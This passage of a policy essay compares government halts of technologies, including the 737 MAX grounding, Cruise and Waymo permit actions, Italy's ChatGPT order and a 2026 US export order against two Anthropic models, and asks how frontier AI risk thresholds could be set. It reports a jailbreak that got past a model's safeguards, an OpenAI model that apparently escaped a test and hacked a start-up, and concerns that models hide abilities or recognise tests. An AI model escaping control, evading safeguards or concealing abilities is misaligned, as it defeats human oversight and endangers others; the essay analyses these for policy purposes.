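John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, did go abroad with a related technique. He replaced the nucleus of a donor's egg with the mother's so her child would not inherit a disease carried in her mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy and have a little of their own DNA. His team made the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico in 2015, and a boy was born in 2016. Zhang said Mexico had no rules. He went there months before Congress passed the rider, so he was avoiding the FDA's ordinary requirement for permission. When he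 later sought a meeting with the FDA about a trial, the rider prevented the agency from considering it. In 2017 the FDA told him to stop advertising the treatment.

Britain legalised mitochondrial donation in 2015 under a licensing system, and doctors in Newcastle reported eight births in 2025. American families who might have benefited could not join a lawful trial at home. The wording Congress used to block embryo editing also covered mitochondrial donation, and the FDA had no discretion to allow it.

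### How far people complied

The clearest case of compliance predates the rider. In the late 1990s a few American clinics added material from a donor's egg to patients' eggs, which passed some of the donor's mitochondrial DNA to the babies. In 2001 the FDA sent clinics a letter saying that this needed its permission. The clinics were licensed medical businesses with known addresses, and they stopped after that one letter.

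Nobody knows how many embryo-editing trials the rider has prevented. The FDA is barred from acknowledging applications, so there is no public count of them, and a company that knows its application won't be considered has little reason to submit one. Investors may have stayed away from Bootstrap Bio because of the law, the state of the science or the company itself. Scientific caution and the option of choosing a healthy embryo would have kept the number of trials small even without the rider.

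Secret births are even harder to rule out. An edited child would look like any other, and a clinic needs only a small team, ordinary IVF equipment and the editing tools. The world learned about He's twins and Zhang's patient largely because both men wanted recognition. Someone who wanted only a healthy child or a paying client would have good reason to keep quiet.

Even so, the rider shows that Congress can stop private companies from using a technology without calculating its risk or paying for a new enforcement agency. It could do this because the companies already needed the FDA's permission. For AI, Congress would first have to create a licence, which it could then suspend in a sentence or two. If that licence let training begin whenever the regulator failed to object in time, a future Congress that cut the regulator's budget would speed AI up.

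## Grounded aircraft and suspended driverless cars

Aircraft makers and robotaxi companies already need the kind of permits that Congress would have to create for AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliner designs, individual planes and the airlines that fly them. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars. Either regulator can stop a product within hours by withdrawing its permission. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. The DMV suspended the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023 and barred its rival Waymo from freeways in November 2026.

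### Two crashes and a possible shared cause

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 more.

China and Indonesia grounded the plane the next day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March, and Canada on the 13th. The FAA, which had certified the MAX, grounded it a few hours after Canada did. By then more than 40 countries had acted, according to MIT Technology Review's *An emergency order has now grounded Boeing 737 Max jets*. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) called the American order a retreat from the agency's earlier strategy of reaffirming that the plane was safe.

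The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) prohibited American airlines from flying the MAX anywhere and everyone else from flying it in the United States. Planes already in the air could finish their flights. The order relied on a federal law that lets the FAA's head issue orders with immediate effect in an air safety emergency. An airline that disobeyed could lose its operating certificate. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order, but Boeing supported it.

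The evidence in the order was fairly thin. Wreckage and satellite tracking showed "some similarities" between the two accidents, which raised the possibility of a shared cause. But planes of one type share a design, so two similar crashes were a much better reason to ground them all than the 2010 blowout was to stop rigs of different designs.

After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, as a House committee revealed in December 2019. The agency warned pilots and let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Measuring the risk did not settle whether to ground the plane, because officials still had to decide whether a warning was enough in the meantime, and they wrongly judged that it was.

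### What Boeing had to fix

The March order set no standard for returning to service and was to last until the FAA decided the emergency no longer required it. The agency then spent 20 months working out what Boeing and the airlines had to do.

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the plane met the oncoming air. In both crashes that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

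Boeing's new software compares readings from two sensors and switches MCAS off if they disagree. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the controls. The FAA (2020) also required new cockpit procedures, rerouted wiring, a sensor test and a readiness flight before a plane returned to service. Pilots needed special training, including simulator time that Boeing had promised airlines they would not need.

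The review went well beyond the fault that had caused the crashes. The FAA identified six design issues, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25* classes only three as purely about MCAS. Boeing had hoped the plane would fly again in 2019. Once a product is grounded, its regulator has time and good reason to look for other faults, so a halt with open-ended conditions for lifting it tends to lengthen.

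Still, the FAA could set a standard for returning the 737 MAX to service because investigators had recovered the flight recorders and worked out what had failed. Engineers could then reproduce the failure in a simulator and test the fix in flight. The agency could judge the result against existing rules, under which any failure likely to destroy an airliner had to be "extremely improbable", which engineers read as about once in a billion flight hours. It also had decades of records showing that modern jets had fewer than one fatal crash per million flights, while the MAX had suffered two in well under a million. A comparable standard for AI would need an agreed list of failures and a way to test for them, and nobody has decades of AI accident data to use as a benchmark.

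A later grounding in the 737 MAX family shows that planes can return to service sooner when the fault is known. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded 171 planes. Airlines could inspect the panels and their bolts, and the first planes were back in service within three weeks.

### What the grounding cost, and who had checked the plane

The FAA lifted its grounding order on 18 November 2020. *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* (Levin, 2020) described the grounding as the longest of a jetliner in US history. US passenger flights on the MAX had resumed by the end of December. Canada and the European Union cleared the aircraft in January 2021 after their own reviews, and Chinese airlines began flying it again in January 2023.

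In January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost of the 737 MAX grounding at about $18.6 billion, including $8.3 billion in compensation to airlines and the rest from disrupted production. That estimate predates the pandemic, so it doesn't include losses from the collapse in air travel. Boeing kept building the MAX for most of the grounding, stopping for about four months in 2020. It had about 450 finished planes waiting for delivery when the grounding ended, according to Business Traveler USA's *FAA Lifts Ban on 737 Max* (2020). In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, though part of that sum was compensation it had already counted.

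The charge arose from the original certification. The FAA lets a manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking, partly because the company has more engineers who understand the product. The agency had left much of the work on the MAX to Boeing. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and as a result the pilots' manuals did not mention the system. Laris, Aratani and Duncan (2020) reported that investigators blamed lax government oversight as well as the company.

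The FAA delegated less the second time. FAA (2020) reports that the agency itself inspected each MAX built since the grounding and kept the power to certify it. An AI regulator would depend even more on the companies' knowledge of their own models, and under the White House Accord the companies hire the auditors. The MAX case is a warning about that arrangement, but it is also evidence that a regulator can review a product independently if it has the authority and can keep the product out of service during the review.

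### Cruise and the missing part of the story

California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing with no driver, and deployment, meaning service to the public. Rules that the California DMV adopted in April 2026 require a company to complete 50,000 test miles at each of the first two stages before it can apply to deploy passenger cars, according to the agency's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

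On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misjudged the collision, and the car then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October, with immediate effect and no set end date. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, the video Cruise first showed its officials ended before the dragging, which they learned about from another agency. Cruise insisted it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired later reported that employees had tried to play all of it over a poor internet connection but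 had not mentioned the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

Losing the permits was a far heavier penalty than the fine. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country within two days, although California had no power outside the state. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it cut about a quarter of its staff in December. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver and later resumed supervised driving, but it never returned to driverless service. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, Cruise is the only company that has lost both driverless permits.

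General Motors blamed the cost of expansion and growing competition, and Cruise had been losing large sums before the accident. But Cruise also lost more than a year to the suspension while Waymo kept growing. Halting one company helps its rivals, so an AI company that expected to be the only one stopped would have a strong reason to hide an accident. A licensing agency can counter this by punishing concealment with the loss of the licence, as the DMV did. An AI regulator that could only impose fines would have much less power over companies of this size.

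### Waymo's freeway bar

The DMV's action against Waymo in November 2026 was much narrower. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had already paused freeway rides in May after its cars drove into construction zones. In June it filed a recall describing more than a dozen such incidents, and it later resumed service. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* is the source for these dates.

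On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the incursions kept happening. The incidents it cited involved no injuries or collisions. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that these incidents followed restrictions and corrective measures dating from May, so the DMV had already seen one fix fail. The ban applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), and Waymo still carries passengers on ordinary streets.

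To return, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The company can meet this condition through its own engineering, unlike the utilities that had to wait for a federal waste store. However, the DMV has not published a pass mark or a timeline.

*Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Waymo said it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated its performance. The restriction covered Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order has no force. Cruise had done the same in 2023. A company whose cars all run similar software would struggle to explain why a fault that is dangerous in San Francisco is acceptable in Phoenix. For the same reason, a halt on one AI model could spread beyond the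 place that ordered it, though only to other uses of that model.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles and that one recall still had no fix at the end of the month.

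All this happened to a company with a very good safety record. Waymo calculates that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, checked a smaller sample of about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The institute warned that federal data were too poor to monitor a large expansion continuously, since only Waymo volunteers its mileage.

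These figures cannot show whether the DMV was right, because Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. Even if Waymo's average safety record on freeways were good, a car that keeps driving towards road workers would be unacceptable. The DMV identified this one dangerous behaviour and stopped the cars in the one setting where it kept appearing, so it did not need to decide whether Waymo was safer than people overall. The drawback is that some passengers will instead travel by freeway with human drivers, who may be more dangerous. Nobody has published a comparison of Waymo and human drivers on freeways.

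### Stopping use while engineering continues

All three halts stopped the public from using a product but let engineers keep working on it. The FAA's order allowed passenger-free test flights and experimental certificates for design changes. Cruise could keep testing with a safety driver, and Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists at the wheel. Boeing got its plane back into service through this work, and Waymo hopes to return the same way.

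An order withdrawing an AI model from customers would be similar to grounding the MAX or suspending driverless cars. An order against new training runs would be more like forbidding Boeing to design aircraft, and neither regulator did anything like that. The stopgap that Lifland and colleagues propose is nearly the reverse of the MAX grounding, since customers would keep using existing models while development stopped. A company could not regain permission to train by training a safer model, so the condition for lifting the order would have to be something else, such as better methods for testing existing models.

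People still have good reason to propose a moratorium on frontier AI, because a company can keep using a model in-house after withdrawing it from customers, whereas a grounded plane is harmless.

However, a permit can also cover stages before commercial use. California requires one for testing driverless cars on public roads, because a test car can hit a bystander as easily as a taxi can, but not for testing in simulations or on private tracks. An AI licence based on the same principle would be required as soon as a model could harm people outside the company. For a model able to break into other computer systems, that could be during training.

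## Government orders that took AI models offline: Italy in 2023, the United States in 2026

Italy in 2023 and the United States in 2026 both took leading AI models offline using laws written for other purposes. Neither country required companies to get a licence before releasing a model, so neither government could suspend a permit, as California did with Cruise. Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT over its use of personal data. The US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign.

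### Italy's order against ChatGPT

ChatGPT suffered a data breach on 20 March 2023. Ten days later, the president of Italy's data protection authority (the Garante) issued an urgent order under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The order temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. It took effect on receipt, and the company responded by blocking ChatGPT there, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

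La Voce di New York's *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia* (2023) reports that the Garante's main objection, ahead of the breach, was that OpenAI had collected personal data on a huge scale to train its models without a legal basis. OpenAI had also failed to tell the people concerned. The GDPR requires a legal ground, such as consent, for any use of personal data. The Garante therefore needed only a plausible case that OpenAI was breaking duties that already applied to every company handling Europeans' data, and did not have to decide whether ChatGPT was dangerous or what AI might do in future.

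OpenAI offered to cooperate within days, and its executives met the Garante's board by video on 5 April. Six days later the board set out nine measures in *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (Garante privacy, 2023). It would suspend the halt once OpenAI had carried out the first seven, which were due by 30 April. They required OpenAI to:

- explain on its website how it used people's data in training, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT
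- give people in Italy a way to object to that use, and to have false information about them corrected or erased
- stop treating its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on their consent or its own "legitimate interest"
- show its privacy notice to new and returning users and ask them their age

The other two measures had later deadlines. OpenAI had to submit a plan for verifying ages and run an information campaign in the Italian media.

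OpenAI could complete the first seven measures without changing the model, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April, about four weeks after the order. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* mentions a more visible privacy policy and a new form for Europeans who did not want OpenAI to train on their data. The halt had an unusually clear exit condition because the Garante listed specific tasks that the company could complete by itself. But the tasks were modest. None required OpenAI to retrain or withdraw a model, even though the Garante had questioned whether the training was lawful.

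### The fine that a court annulled

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for violations that included failing to report the breach and training its models without first identifying a legal basis. It also accused OpenAI of never carrying out the information campaign. If that is right, the company met the conditions for restoring its service but neglected one that fell due afterwards, when the regulator had less leverage.

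A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator for cross-border data use. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base in February 2024, a month after the Garante opened formal proceedings. The judge held in Tribunale di Roma (2026) that the Garante should then have handed the case to Ireland. She did not consider OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* points out that the court therefore never examined whether OpenAI had broken privacy law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts the annulled fine as the only such fine in Europe.

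The judgment did not concern the 2023 halt, which came before Ireland took over responsibility. The judge also noted that any national regulator may still adopt provisional measures when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. Regulators therefore still have the emergency power to stop a service, even though the penalty no longer stands. A company that moved its European base could escape a slow investigation in one country more easily than an order that takes effect on receipt.

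### Three days from launch to shutdown

The American case began on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government, including up to 30 days of government access to a model before release. It disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as the law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

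A week later, on Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners, who used it to find and fix weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was released to the public with safeguards that included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release (Reuters, published in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

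Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, according to Fortune (2026). Senior officials held an emergency meeting and asked Anthropic to take the models down itself within 24 hours. Anthropic refused, according to Digital Today, citing Politico.

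At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. Bloomberg obtained a copy and quoted it in a report that News Times reposted as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic needed a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including those working in the United States. It would last "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

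Anthropic disabled both models for all users that night. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

### Objections, talks and the end of the suspension

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government on 14 June to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department the next day, and talks continued almost daily.

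On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked what facts supported his finding, whether he had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked what criteria he would use to lift the order and who in the administration would decide. The questions concern much the same gaps that Judge Feldman found in the first drilling moratorium.

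Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It asked a federal judge in Washington to set the order aside and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

Lutnick relaxed the order on Friday 26 June. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that organisations on an approved list could use Mythos 5 without a licence, as could foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed offline. The same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI had received no such order and was responding to a request.

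On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and access returned on 1 July. His letter recorded three commitments from Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic published more detail. Before broadly releasing a model that advances abilities relevant to national security, it would give officials earlier access to the model and its safeguards. It also promised prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, dedicated staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a voluntary industry standard.

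Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane objects that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and offers no hearing or appeal. The firm's lawyers had represented Legion, but the objection is fair. The Garante published its conditions twelve days after its order, so any other company could read them and adjust. Anthropic's rivals could learn from the American letters only that they should stay on good terms with the Commerce Department. Lutnick gave much the same impression in September, when he told Axios that he now trusted the company because "They've done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026).

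### How an export rule reached a chatbot

Lutnick's order combined several parts of export law.

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of items with both civilian and military uses. Its detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations, cover software and technical information as well as goods.
2. One section of the Act allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Commerce had never used this power before, according to an export-control expert whom Reuters consulted.
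3. Under the regulations, Commerce can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The letter takes effect at once, with no public consultation. The provision that Lutnick cited applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.
4. A "deemed export" happens inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner there, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreigners.

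The last rule explains how an export order could bar an engineer in San Francisco from a model she had helped to build.

Commerce sends "is informed" letters fairly often, usually to stop a chip company from selling to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this one unprecedented in breadth because it applied to every foreigner in the world. A risk that Chinese or Russian spies might use a model is a much weaker reason to keep it from a hospital in Canada than from China and Russia, unless Anthropic had no means of telling the users apart.

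### Whether using a model is an export

The most serious legal doubt is whether Anthropic exported anything. Someone who uses Fable 5 exchanges text with Anthropic's computers over the internet, but the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, never leave those computers. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that three Commerce opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, concluded that remote access to software was not an export, and that companies have relied on them since. In January 2026 the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let Commerce regulate such access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

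*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three things that Commerce might have meant to control. The first is the model's weights, which fit the law best, but controlling them would affect only employees who can access them. The second is dangerous output, such as working attack code, which could count as "technology" because the regulations define that term as information needed to develop or use other controlled items. The third is any access to the running model, which is how Anthropic described the order. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter. In it, Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their output would help to make.

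The government could reply that access to a model gives away more than it seems to, because a rival can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of using this technique, called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the reply weak, because Commerce's settled deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs, even though engineers can laboriously work back from one to something like its source code. The comparison with software is a good one, though distilling a model at scale may be easier than reconstructing a program.

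Another possible defence is that the regulations exempt software that is already widely available, and hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. But this is hard to reconcile with the argument about access, because if letting people use the model did not give them Anthropic's technology, it did not publish that technology either.

Legion also raised free speech. A separate law on economic emergencies forbids the president from blocking trade in "informational materials", and Legion argued that a model's answers qualify. Lutnick had not relied on that law, so the argument would have helped Legion only indirectly. A halt on training would also raise the larger question of how far the Constitution protects a model's output.

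Legion's suit also claimed that Lutnick had exceeded his powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion had good reason to argue this, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. A company therefore cannot easily win the way Hornbeck did, by showing that officials explained their decision badly. No court ruled on the claim. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, and Anthropic chose to negotiate.

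### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that the jailbreak made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon. Sacks also said officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when the company refused. Press reports also cited a fear that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that this claim came from a single source and that Anthropic said officials had never raised it.

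Anthropic's own warnings supported part of the government's case. The company had said for months that models of this class could hack better than almost any human. Safeguards were the only difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so an official who believed the warnings had reason to worry about any hole in the safeguards.

Anthropic replied that the security gap was very small. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which turned up a few minor vulnerabilities. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence, with no written details. It argued that if this were the standard for recalling a model, no developer could release a new one. After two weeks of tests, it reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case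 Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an attack, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

These are a company's tests of its own product, but the government has published nothing to contradict them, and the security experts who wrote to Lutnick took Anthropic's side. On the public evidence, Anthropic was right about this jailbreak. But its tests could not show what the next jailbreak would uncover, and officials had only a day or so to judge. A pause of a few days while engineers from both sides checked the finding would have been much easier to defend than a bar on every foreigner with no end date.

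Hoefer says the underlying policy choice is whether to restrict a model only when it adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools, or whenever it has a dangerous ability, even if that ability is available elsewhere. Anthropic argued on the first basis, while Lutnick never explained which he was using. The second is easier to administer and safer if an ability cannot be taken back once it spreads, but it would cover nearly every frontier model.

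Lutnick settled for an exit condition that Anthropic could meet. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic maintained that no developer can make a model completely proof against jailbreaks. If Lutnick had required that, his order, like California's nuclear law, would have set a condition that nobody knew how to meet.

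Suspicion of his motives remains. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted the company. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. These facts don't prove that the order was a punishment, and outsiders have no way to tell when officials act by private letter, against one company, on evidence they do not publish.

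### Why export law is a poor tool for a general halt

The June order shows that the US government can stop sales of a frontier model within hours and without a new law. Enforcement required no inspectors, because anyone could see whether Fable 5 was running. The order probably also influenced companies that received no letter. Spencer Fane argues that such orders make the voluntary process of 2 June compulsory in practice, and OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 is consistent with that argument.

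The letter left most development unrestricted. It covered two finished models, so Anthropic could still train others, and its American staff could keep working on Fable and Mythos. It affected research only by shutting out foreign employees, who Rozenshtein pointed out might include the people best able to fix the fault. Commerce restored their access to Mythos after two weeks. A lasting bar on foreign employees' access at all the leading companies would slow their work considerably, since they depend on foreign researchers. But the companies' chips would keep running, and some of the excluded researchers would take their knowledge to laboratories abroad.

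Even the worldwide shutdown was partly an accident. Lutnick's order applied to foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A company that verified citizenship could obey the same order and keep serving Americans, so every developer now has a reason to verify it.

To cover the whole industry, Commerce would have to write to each company separately or, as Mayer Brown suggests it could, publish a general control on models with certain technical features. Either way, the licence would concern transfers to foreigners. A company that trained a model in Texas with American staff and used it only to speed up its own research would export nothing. People who fear recursive self-improvement worry most about this use. A long halt would also give companies time and reason to get a court ruling, which Anthropic did not get.

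Some members of Congress want a more direct power. In July, after an OpenAI model escaped from a test and hacked a start-up, Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the letter to Lutnick, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the act would let the federal cybersecurity agency order developers to install the means to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. This power would not depend on the nationality of a model's users. But it is designed for misbehaving systems, and a company that had shut one down could still train its successor.

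## Whether regulators can set a risk threshold for frontier AI

Lutnick never published the standard he used in June to judge the danger of Anthropic's models, and critics of a moratorium doubt that any official could write a good one. Ng complained in 2023 about governments pausing technologies they do not understand. The critics' full objection has four steps.

1. To halt AI development, a government must draw a line between manageable and unmanageable risk.
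2. To draw that line, it must know what effects AI will have.
3. Nobody knows this, and regulators know less than the companies.
4. Any line they drew would therefore be arbitrary.

The third step is largely true in 2026. The other steps are weaker, but each raises a problem that anyone drafting a halt would have to address.

### Halting an activity without measuring its risk

To order a halt, a government needs a rule about which activities must stop, but it does not need to measure risk. Congress, NIH and Salazar all imposed restrictions without estimating the probability of harm. Congress keeps edited embryos out of clinics by excluding a whole category of trials, NIH ranked recombinant DNA experiments by how bad the worst plausible result would be, and Salazar stopped drilling because of the damage another blowout could do.

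The problem of judging risk arises again when the halt is due to end. A law could set a fixed end date, but development would then resume however dangerous it was. If the law set a test instead, someone would have to know what result should count as a pass. The first step of the objection is therefore much stronger against an exit condition than against the decision to stop.

How much officials need to know also depends on what they are deciding. Biologists in 1975 could rank experiments by risk without knowing the odds of an epidemic. An AI regulator could rank kinds of training the same way if researchers agreed on which are more dangerous, but in late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about this.

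The exact figure in the last step is always partly arbitrary. There is no special reason to set a speed limit at 70 miles an hour rather than 69 or 71, but the limit still makes roads safer because faster driving is generally more dangerous. A limit is bad when it does not correspond to the level of danger, which was Feldman's complaint about the 500-foot limit on drilling.

### Acting before anyone knows the effects

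The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they cannot foresee its harms well enough to know what to change. By the time the harms are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission that, early in the twentieth century, thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

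Both sides of the AI dispute can use Collingridge's dilemma. Critics of a moratorium can point out that officials would probably regulate the equivalent of dust, and supporters can answer that waiting for clear evidence means waiting until control is very hard. Collingridge himself advised choosing options that people can easily correct later. That favours a pause to some extent, because a government can lift a pause but nobody can recall a model's weights once they have spread across the internet. (The lead that a foreign rival gained in the meantime might be just as hard to recover.)

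Supporters often go further and argue that if nobody knows whether the next model is safe, the burden of proof should fall on the company that wants to build it. American law treats medicines this way, requiring a drug company to show the FDA that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it.

A drug company can meet that burden because doctors agree on how to run a clinical trial and roughly on what result is good enough. AI developers have no accepted test for showing that a frontier model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. If the law required proof of safety today, no company could supply it, and the pause would become a ban in practice. California's condition on nuclear waste had the same effect for fifty years.

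A legislature could avoid this by setting requirements that companies know how to meet. For example, it could list certain kinds of fault and require developers to fix every one that outside testers find. It could also give the regulator a deadline for publishing the tests that developers must pass, and let the halt lapse if the regulator missed it. However, a model could pass every test and still be dangerous.

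Amodei thinks the danger from AI depends on how developers train, test and guard a model, whereas both sides of this argument tend to assume a fixed probability of disaster. If he is right, regulators have more reason to require safeguards than to search for a single number for the risk of "AI".

### Compute thresholds in law

Policymakers have so far set thresholds based on the computation used to train a model rather than on its risk. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs that used more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, uses the same figure to determine which developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act also uses this figure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if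 its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it places extra duties on the developer. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

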